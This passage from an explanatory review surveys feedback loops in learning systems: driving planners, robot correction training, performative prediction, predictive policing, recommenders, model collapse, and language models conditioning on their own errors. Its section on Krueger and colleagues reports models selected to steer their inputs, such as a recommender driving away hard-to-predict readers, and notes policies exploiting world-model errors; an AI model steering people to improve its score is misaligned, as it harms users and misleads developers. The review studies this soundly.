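| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The most accurate predictor of human driving, PDM-Open, was among the worst at driving. It is a small network whose only inputs are the car's own motion and the center line of its route. IDM predicted human driving least accurately but drove better than every learned planner. It is a formula, more than twenty years old, that follows the middle of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

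In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human, then extrapolated its own small errors and eventually left the road, a failure the open-loop test missed.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner can get a much better open-loop score without driving any better. Planners in nuPlan predict a path eight seconds ahead, but the car's controller uses only the first two seconds. PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to adjust only the part after two seconds. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and left the driving unchanged. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the closed-loop score in traffic that reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58.

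The closed-loop scores also have problems. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting traffic follows a similar formula. However, IDM scored almost the same in replayed traffic, which doesn't use that formula. Replayed traffic can't avoid the tested car, and *NuPlan* (2021) says this causes most of the interventions recorded in such simulations. All the planners also received perfect information about the map and nearby objects, which gives rule-based planners help they wouldn't have on a real road.

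Some models score well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own speed, the cue behind the inertia problem. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied nuScenes, a set of recordings in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. They trained a small network called Ego-MLP on the car's speed, acceleration, turning and route command, with no camera input. Its planned positions were off by 0.35 meters on average. Two much more complex camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 meters when they also received the car's motion. Without the motion data, their errors rose to 1.25 and 1.03 meters, worse than the 0.83 meters from continuing straight at the current speed.

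Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank camera images. It could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly changed. Setting its speed input to 100 meters per second made the paths absurd. Counting road boundary crossings did reveal a difference between Ego-MLP, whose paths crossed the boundary 2.93% of the time, and UniAD, whose paths crossed it 1.59% of the time.

These were all open-loop tests, so they don't show how VAD would drive. The nuPlan results provide some closed-loop evidence. PlanCNN, which drove best among the learned planners, received no information about the car's own motion. When Dauner and colleagues gave two seconds of past motion to a version of PDM-Open without the center line, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score in replayed traffic fell from 50 to 34.

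Newer planners still perform differently in open-loop tests, which compare their output with recorded driving, and closed-loop tests, in which their actions affect what happens next. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large difference for planners based on diffusion and flow matching, now the most common kind, which generate a path by gradually refining random noise. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, longer training on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error in its group of variants but also added the most scenes in which the car scored zero through its own fault.

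### Practice inside a learned simulator

Comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, trains its policy on simulated rollouts built from real recordings. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators. One estimates the distance to everything in a camera image, then redraws the scene from wherever the policy has moved the car. This applies Pomerleau's image shifting continuously while the policy drives.

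Redrawing camera images to show the car off its recorded path, as a remedy for drift, works for shifts of up to about four meters, but the redrawn images contain distortions that grow with distance from that path. The policy learned to predict the correct action from these distortions. Real cameras don't produce them, so the redrawing introduced a new false cue.

The other simulator is a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's new position. Comma.ai trained it on as many as 400,000 one-minute recordings. The model also takes as input where the human driver was a few seconds later, and it plots a path there from the policy's current position. This path shows what the policy should have done, so it replaces the expert's correction in DAgger and no person has to provide one.

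A world model's errors compound too, because it generates each image partly from images it generated earlier. Goff and colleagues reduced this by adding noise to the earlier images during training, which they found essential. The model still understated movements, showing less than half a meter of sideways shift when they commanded half a meter. Policies trained in the two simulators now run in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

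Several developers use reinforcement learning in such simulators. *AXE* (2026) first trains a policy to imitate real driving logs, then trains it further in a simulator, where each run ends as soon as the car crashes or leaves the road. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its driving teacher entirely by reinforcement learning, in worlds built from nuPlan recordings. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains its policy in imagined runs of only three seconds, which gives the world model's errors little time to grow.

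Most of the reported gains also come from simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) found fewer collisions and more completed scenarios after practice in a world model, but it measured both in simulation. For *X-World 1.6* (2026), the evidence from real roads consists of improvements the company's own testers noticed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy can exploit a world model's errors, which makes its expected results look better than they are, so physical tests remain necessary.

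### Robots corrected on the job

Robot builders can let a policy fail on the real task more cheaply than car makers can, because a dropped cup rarely injures anyone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. After initial training on demonstrations, RECAP repeats four steps:

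1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Software uses those predictions to label each action as good or bad, according to whether it improved the outlook. Human corrections always count as good.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot works, the software sets the label to "good".

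This resembles conditioning a game-playing model on winning, except that the label applies to single actions instead of whole games.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the policy trained on demonstrations for each task. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. In box assembly, where each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections, output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

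RECAP doesn't always need corrections. In a test that required folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, the robot reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 unaided attempts. Amin and colleagues think corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because operators disrupt the robot's work when they take over and can't easily improve subtle qualities such as speed.

RECAP changes both the data and the training method, so its gains can't be credited entirely to either one. Amin and colleagues also used two other reinforcement learning methods to train on the same data, and both struggled to improve on the starting policy. The extra data alone were therefore not enough to produce the gains.

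Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, isolate the effect of corrections more cleanly. They started with the same demonstrations in both conditions, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which an operator took over when the robot was failing. They collected the corrected runs in four rounds and retrained the model after each. For each task, both conditions used the same model and training settings.

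| Task | Success at the start | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

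The corrections did better even though training used only the parts of each corrected run in which the operator was in control, which left much of the run unused. The real-robot figures come from 25 attempts each. A result of 23 successes in 25 is consistent with a true success rate of about 74% to 99%, which is precise enough to establish a large gain but not to show that a robot is reliable.

Other robots have improved by similar amounts. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), software constructed corrections for situations where the robot had failed. Average success on five real tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two, with 20 new runs per round. Singh and Tokekar (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, raised success on three precision tasks from 33.3% to 75.0%. Like online residual imitation, their method trains a small add-on network, but it uses human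 corrections only to decide when and in which directions the robot should experiment, and the task reward determines the robot's final behavior.

Training a robot on corrections of its failures helps more than training it on its own successes. In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs that completed simulated tasks from the situations in which a robot policy had failed. Training on these corrections together with the policy's own successes raised its success rate on one set of ten tasks from 79.4% to 87.8%, while training on its successes alone raised it to 81.4%. On three other tasks, where the policy had no successes to learn from, corrections raised its success rate from 0% to 30%.

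### Where plain cloning worked

Plain cloning did well on some of the same systems. Every version of ChauffeurNet worked well in tests of stopping at signs and red lights and following a lane, including the one that could not recover from a bad starting position. After training on demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robot was already close to the maximum success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts, and RECAP mainly made it faster. Another 100 demonstrations raised the breakfast robot's success rate from 4% to 76%, although the task has six stages and takes about two minutes.

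That last result counts against the idea that cloning always fails on long tasks. These cases fit the theoretical results better if the demonstrations covered most of the situations the robot or car later encountered, but the researchers did not measure this directly. More demonstrations don't guarantee better coverage, since they made the fridge-opening robot worse.

An operator who takes over from a drifting robot shows it how to recover, but also provides examples in which a false cue no longer matches the right action. Either effect could raise the success rate, so we can't tell from a higher rate which fault the corrections repaired. Pomerleau could trace ALVINN's swerving to its use of the ditch as a cue because the network had only five hidden units. This would be much harder with the policy trained with RECAP, which has more than four billion parameters.

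## Systems retrained on data their own predictions have changed

Unlike physical objects, people respond to predictions, so if a company retrains its model on records of how people behaved, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one. This feedback passes through the training data and can take weeks or months, whereas a language model's output can become part of its input within a single conversation.

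Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. In both cases, deploying a model changes the data that the next model will learn from.

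### Where repeated retraining leads

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on each video, and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Visitors watch one of these videos for an average of 10 + 0.5p minutes, where p is the prediction. If the first model predicts 10, visitors watch for 15 minutes on average. A model retrained on those records predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5, and later predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 produces an average of 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction *performatively stable*.

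The result depends on how strongly the prediction affects the outcome:

| Mean outcome | First prediction | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5p | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| 10 − 0.5p | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 10 + p | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | No limit |
| 10 + 1.5p | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.25 | No limit |

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the general rule. If the mean outcome is c + bp when the model predicts p, the stable prediction is c/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. Retraining therefore converges only if b is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many parameters, provided, among other conditions, that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if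 people react abruptly. For example, if an event never happens when the prediction is at least 50% and always happens when it is lower, retraining alternates between predicting 100% and 0% forever.

A stable prediction can hide how much of the outcome the system caused. At 20 minutes, the model matches the records perfectly, although half of the watching time comes from the promotion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The promotion's effect can be calculated from the earlier rounds. The predictions 10, 15 and 17.5 rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so b is 0.5, and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. Hardt proves that two retrainings are enough for this calculation if the video's appeal and the effect of promotion stay the same in the meantime.

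Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop retraining from diverging. With a mean outcome of 10 + 1.5p, a penalty that halves each fitted prediction makes the prediction settle at 20. A better video, with 12 in place of 10, settles at 24, so the site still ranks the two correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. Without a penalty, a video with a mean of 10 + 0.5p settles at 20, while a less appealing one with a mean of 8 + 0.75p settles at 32.

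### Stable predictions and best predictions

The prediction that retraining leaves unchanged may not be the one with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the predicted chance. A prediction of 0.75 is stable because it makes the true chance 0.75. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

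A prediction of 83% lowers the average squared error slightly, to 0.1833, the lowest possible. The prediction is too high, because it raises the true chance of heads to only about 77%, but a coin that lands on heads more often is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this prediction *performatively optimal*. "Optimal" refers only to the model's error. If heads stood for a borrower defaulting, the model would reduce its error by causing more defaults.

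Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error after deployment. *Learning* means predicting the present population better, and *steering* means changing the population to make it easier to predict. In the coin example, retraining involves only learning, so it ends at 75%, and reaching 83% requires steering. In the video example, the two predictions are the same if the random variation in watching time doesn't depend on what the site predicts.

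### Patrols that produce the records for later patrols

Police find crimes partly where they look for them, so a program that directs patrols using crime records also influences those records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this effect using PredPol, a commercial program in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. They ran the algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

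The forecasts for 2011 would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in the two groups. This disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them and adding those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between predicted crime rates in targeted and other areas grew.

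The patrols in this study were hypothetical, and the 20% was an assumption. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn in which red and black balls stand for two districts. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball determines which district an officer visits. The ball goes back, along with another of the same color if the officer finds a crime. If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each color, a district's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%,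 the second district's share approaches 100%, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

In this model the officer records crime accurately on every visit. The error arises because a district with more visits produces more records, and the program uses the number of records as a measure of crime.

Residents' reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to two Oakland districts, where a proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. Using only crimes that police discovered, the simulation ended up sending all patrols there. If residents' reports count equally with police discoveries, their formula gives about 60%, which is still too high but much closer to the proportional split. The calculation assumes that residents report crime equally reliably in both districts,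 which may not be true.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. The remaining records reflect the relative crime rates instead of the number of visits. Like removing the action term in the prize game, this corrects for the system's choice of what to observe. In 300 simulated years with PredPol, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right split, while the uncorrected ones varied widely from run to run.

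The field evidence is more reassuring but narrower in scope. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed a randomized trial, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, of an algorithm that Mohler had helped develop. Each day was randomly assigned to the algorithm or a human analyst, and officers received the resulting map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. Over 510 test days, the racial and ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts' areas, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. The number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% in the algorithm's areas and 14.9% in the analysts').

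This trial could not have detected the loop in the Oakland simulations. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not arrests or drug crimes that officers discovered on patrol. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated at random within each division, so any gradual distortion of that division's records could have affected both. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts whose choices may themselves have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for programs that use arrests or discretionary crimes.

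*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with simpler methods that send police to recent or long-standing hot spots. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. But by the last day, the method based on long-standing hot spots detected the most crime in six settings.

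Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. But the result depends on the measure. In five settings, the racial gap in patrol shares changed fastest under the method based on recent hot spots. In some settings, patrols also drifted toward White neighborhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. Feedback can therefore concentrate patrols on different groups in different settings, and replacing the software with a simpler method doesn't remove the feedback.

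### Recommendations and narrowing choice

A recommender system learns from what people choose, and its suggestions influence what they choose next. Whether this narrows choice depends partly on whether we measure variety for each person or across the whole group. Suppose ten readers each read a different book, and a recommender then leads all ten to read the same two bestsellers. Each person now reads two books instead of one, but the number of different titles read by the group falls from ten to two.

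*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated online shopping. As customers followed recommendations more often, each customer's purchases became more varied, but variety across all customers fell sharply. Much of the apparent individual variety consisted of repeated purchases of a few already popular items. Some recommenders made customers much more alike, and others made them slightly less alike.

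*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) distinguishes following more recommendations from following them for longer. When its simulation held the rate of following recommendations fixed and let the feedback continue, each person's choices became less varied over time, for every recommender and dataset tested. Heavy users of recommendations could therefore make more varied choices than light users at a given moment, even while everyone's choices are narrowing.

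Both studies assume a rate at which people follow recommendations. A real test would have to track similar groups of users, with and without recommendations, through several rounds of retraining. In one real case, recommendations did distort the data for another prediction, although the case doesn't concern narrower choice. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac recount that many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related searches to people who weren't ill.

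### Generative models trained on their own output

Text and images from generative models can enter the training data of later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned that repeating this process causes *model collapse*. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the effect they and others found as a loss of variety and rare content.

Sampling alone can make rare phrases disappear when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain phrase, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the phrase is missing from the sample. A model that reproduces only what is in its training data will then never use the phrase, and neither will any model trained on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that errors can also arise because the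 model cannot represent the data or because training does not find the best version of the model. It concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on generated data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers rarely throw away their original data. If each round adds generated data to the existing pool instead of replacing it, the rare phrase remains available to every later model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* confirms that replacing and accumulating data can have very different results, but cites a 2025 proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

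Hardt calculates what would happen with unlimited samples and perfect training. If a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real data, each round multiplies the model's error by λ. With 10% real data, the error halves in about seven rounds. With no real data, the model stays exactly as it was, so collapse must come from the errors that finite samples and imperfect training add, such as the loss of rare phrases.

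In the same calculation, keeping all the data protects the original data but makes a poor first model slow to correct, because old generated data stay in the pool with their mistakes. If every round adds the same amount of data and 10% of it is real, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

More recent work shows that keeping some real data does not always prevent model collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained diffusion models on a mixture with 10% fresh real data. Their output still drifted further from the real data each round, because new errors built up faster than the fresh data could correct them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and others who found collapse even when real and generated data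 were mixed. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a more realistic case, in which fresh real data keep arriving but make up a shrinking share of the total. It measures how many rounds pass before performance falls below a set level.

Some of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the common fear as a model that gets worse each round until it is useless. But its definition requires only that the model perform much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that levels off at a much lower performance than that counts as collapsed under this definition, even though it doesn't keep getting worse.

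These results come from theory and from loops that researchers set up on purpose, so they don't measure how generated text on the web has affected deployed models. Developers already train leading models partly on generated text, but they can choose which text to keep and combine it with human writing. Biased selection can speed up collapse, though, according to a 2026 finding cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*.

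### When training rewards a predictor for changing its inputs

These loops can arise even if the model hasn't learned to influence people. Ordinary retraining fits records that already exist, so it doesn't reward a model for making future records easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training nevertheless teaches a model to do this. A news recommender, for example, could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if such a change would improve the model's score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the training method doesn't teach the model to make the change, and *revealed* if it does.

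In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes the error at the current step. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but can reduce later error by more than that.

Models trained the standard way passed the test, because standard training reduces the error on the current numbers and does not account for the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier numbers to predict later, so they scored better and were copied. This often produced models that failed the test,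 although the measure of error had not changed.

The same reasoning applies to the biased coin, where retraining one model leads to a prediction of 75%, but a company that deployed many models and kept the one with the lowest error would favor 83%. Selecting models by their results after deployment would be enough to produce one that steers its users, even if nobody designed it to. People use this kind of selection deliberately when they retrain a game-playing model on its own wins.

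Changing the data isn't always harmful. A system that warns drivers about collisions should make its predictions false by helping drivers avoid the collisions. The concern is a model that changes people to improve its score when its developers wanted it only to predict them.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which moves each model to a different copy of its environment at every step, so a model that makes its surroundings easier to predict leaves before it can benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. They had programmed the simulated users so that recommendations changed their interests, so the experiment shows the effect of the training method but not how easily real readers' interests would change.

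## Experiments on language models that read their own mistakes

A chatbot's earlier answers become part of the input for its later ones, so researchers can test how it responds to its own mistakes by planting wrong answers in a conversation and changing nothing else.

### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this method to find out why models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model can fail only in carrying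 out the steps.

The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of making a mistake by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of a mistake would reach 50% after about 69 turns. The models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

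Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. One error therefore did not make every later turn count as wrong, and if the error rate had stayed the same, accuracy would have too.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any loss of accuracy comes from length. Any further loss when more of them are wrong, at the same length, comes from the errors. The researchers found both effects and call the second one *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains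 its own earlier ones.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but increasing model size did not remove self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the history already contains some. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains. The same ability lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

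### Reasoning first, trimming the history and checking the work

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models try to solve the task instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may work on each turn more independently because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, which they did not need because the dictionary and all the words were still in the conversation.

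Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning, so writing out some reasoning is not enough by itself. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the Gemma3 models lacked the special training and their old reasoning also stayed in the conversation.

Deleting old turns helped models that don't reason first. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer as the researchers reduced the number of recent turns it could see. But this works only because the latest total summarizes all the earlier turns. An assistant that could no longer see a customer's first message would lack information it needed.

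Telling the models to check their previous total at each turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave leading models of 2025 a long list of words in a single message and measured how many steps they could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six. These scores are more than a year old, so they are better read as a minimum for current models than as an estimate of their ability. They also measure how long a model can keep working accurately within one reply, not the effect of earlier mistakes.

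### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Newer tests show that reasoning does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions to it, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered the average score from 52% to 36% for Qwen3-32B and from 51% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%, but drops that small are uncertain because each set had only 10 to 21 problems.

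Qwen3 reasoning models resisted errors in one experiment but not the other. A likely reason is that a model can compute the running total without reading its earlier replies, whereas Cheng and colleagues' instructions made it read the incorrect draft closely. The draft also addressed the same problem, so the model was more likely to reuse its approach.

The researchers measured this reuse in a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 using four given numbers. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced expressions closer to it in structure than models that had not, even when told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In runs where the model recognized the error unaided, Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy or did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

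These tests used drafts from several models, so they don't isolate how a model responds to its own work. In a further test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### Which part of a long task fails

A wrong running total doesn't show whether the model misread the new number or lost the old total. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored such components separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. All its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in the conversation.

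In 20 runs, the counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding were rare throughout. The model got worse at recognizing duplicates, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to about 1.1% after it. It missed some repeats of codes from 150 or more records earlier, and it increasingly reported new codes as old ones. These false alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. The rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history. This suggests that self-conditioning was not the whole cause, but the comparison is based on very few errors.

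Adding irrelevant text before each record changed which part failed. The counter now broke in all 20 runs, and in all 20 on a second machine, while the effect on copying and adding was too small to detect. Listing the codes already seen cut duplicate errors to about a quarter, but also broke the counter in every run. A developer who adds a memory feature to an agent and checks only whether the agent remembers more could miss this kind of failure.

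Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong value. This differs from self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make new ones more likely. The model still added one at each step, so its later turns would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring.

Repeating the correct value before each message got the counter counting correctly again within two steps in every run. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without this reminder, in 19 when Serval added meaningless text of the same length instead, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, and the counter never recovered in 5 of 15 runs. The experimenter's software supplied the correct value, but a deployed agent would need another reliable source for it.

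### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Users often explain what they want bit by bit, and a model that answers too early has to guess the rest. To study what happens to such guesses, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

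All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it in full, by an average of 39%. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Most of the decline came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only about 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points.

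The models often offered a full solution before they had the necessary facts and then relied on it too heavily after receiving them. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with what the user asked for.

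The researchers also tried repeating the user's information, either once at the end or at every turn. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then a full recap | Recap at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

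After the final recap, the model has all the pieces in one message, as in the second column. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, so the earlier conversation hurt its performance even when no information was missing. That conversation contained the model's own premature answers, but it was also longer and more confusing. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by correcting the model's answers, which this experiment didn't do.

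Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model and that the model's ability is intact. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models do worse when information arrives gradually. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in a long conversation as they would if given the complete instruction at once, which restored 92% to 100% of single-turn performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability.

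### False claims that lead to more false claims

An early mistake can also affect the rest of a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then in use 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no, then justified the answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685).

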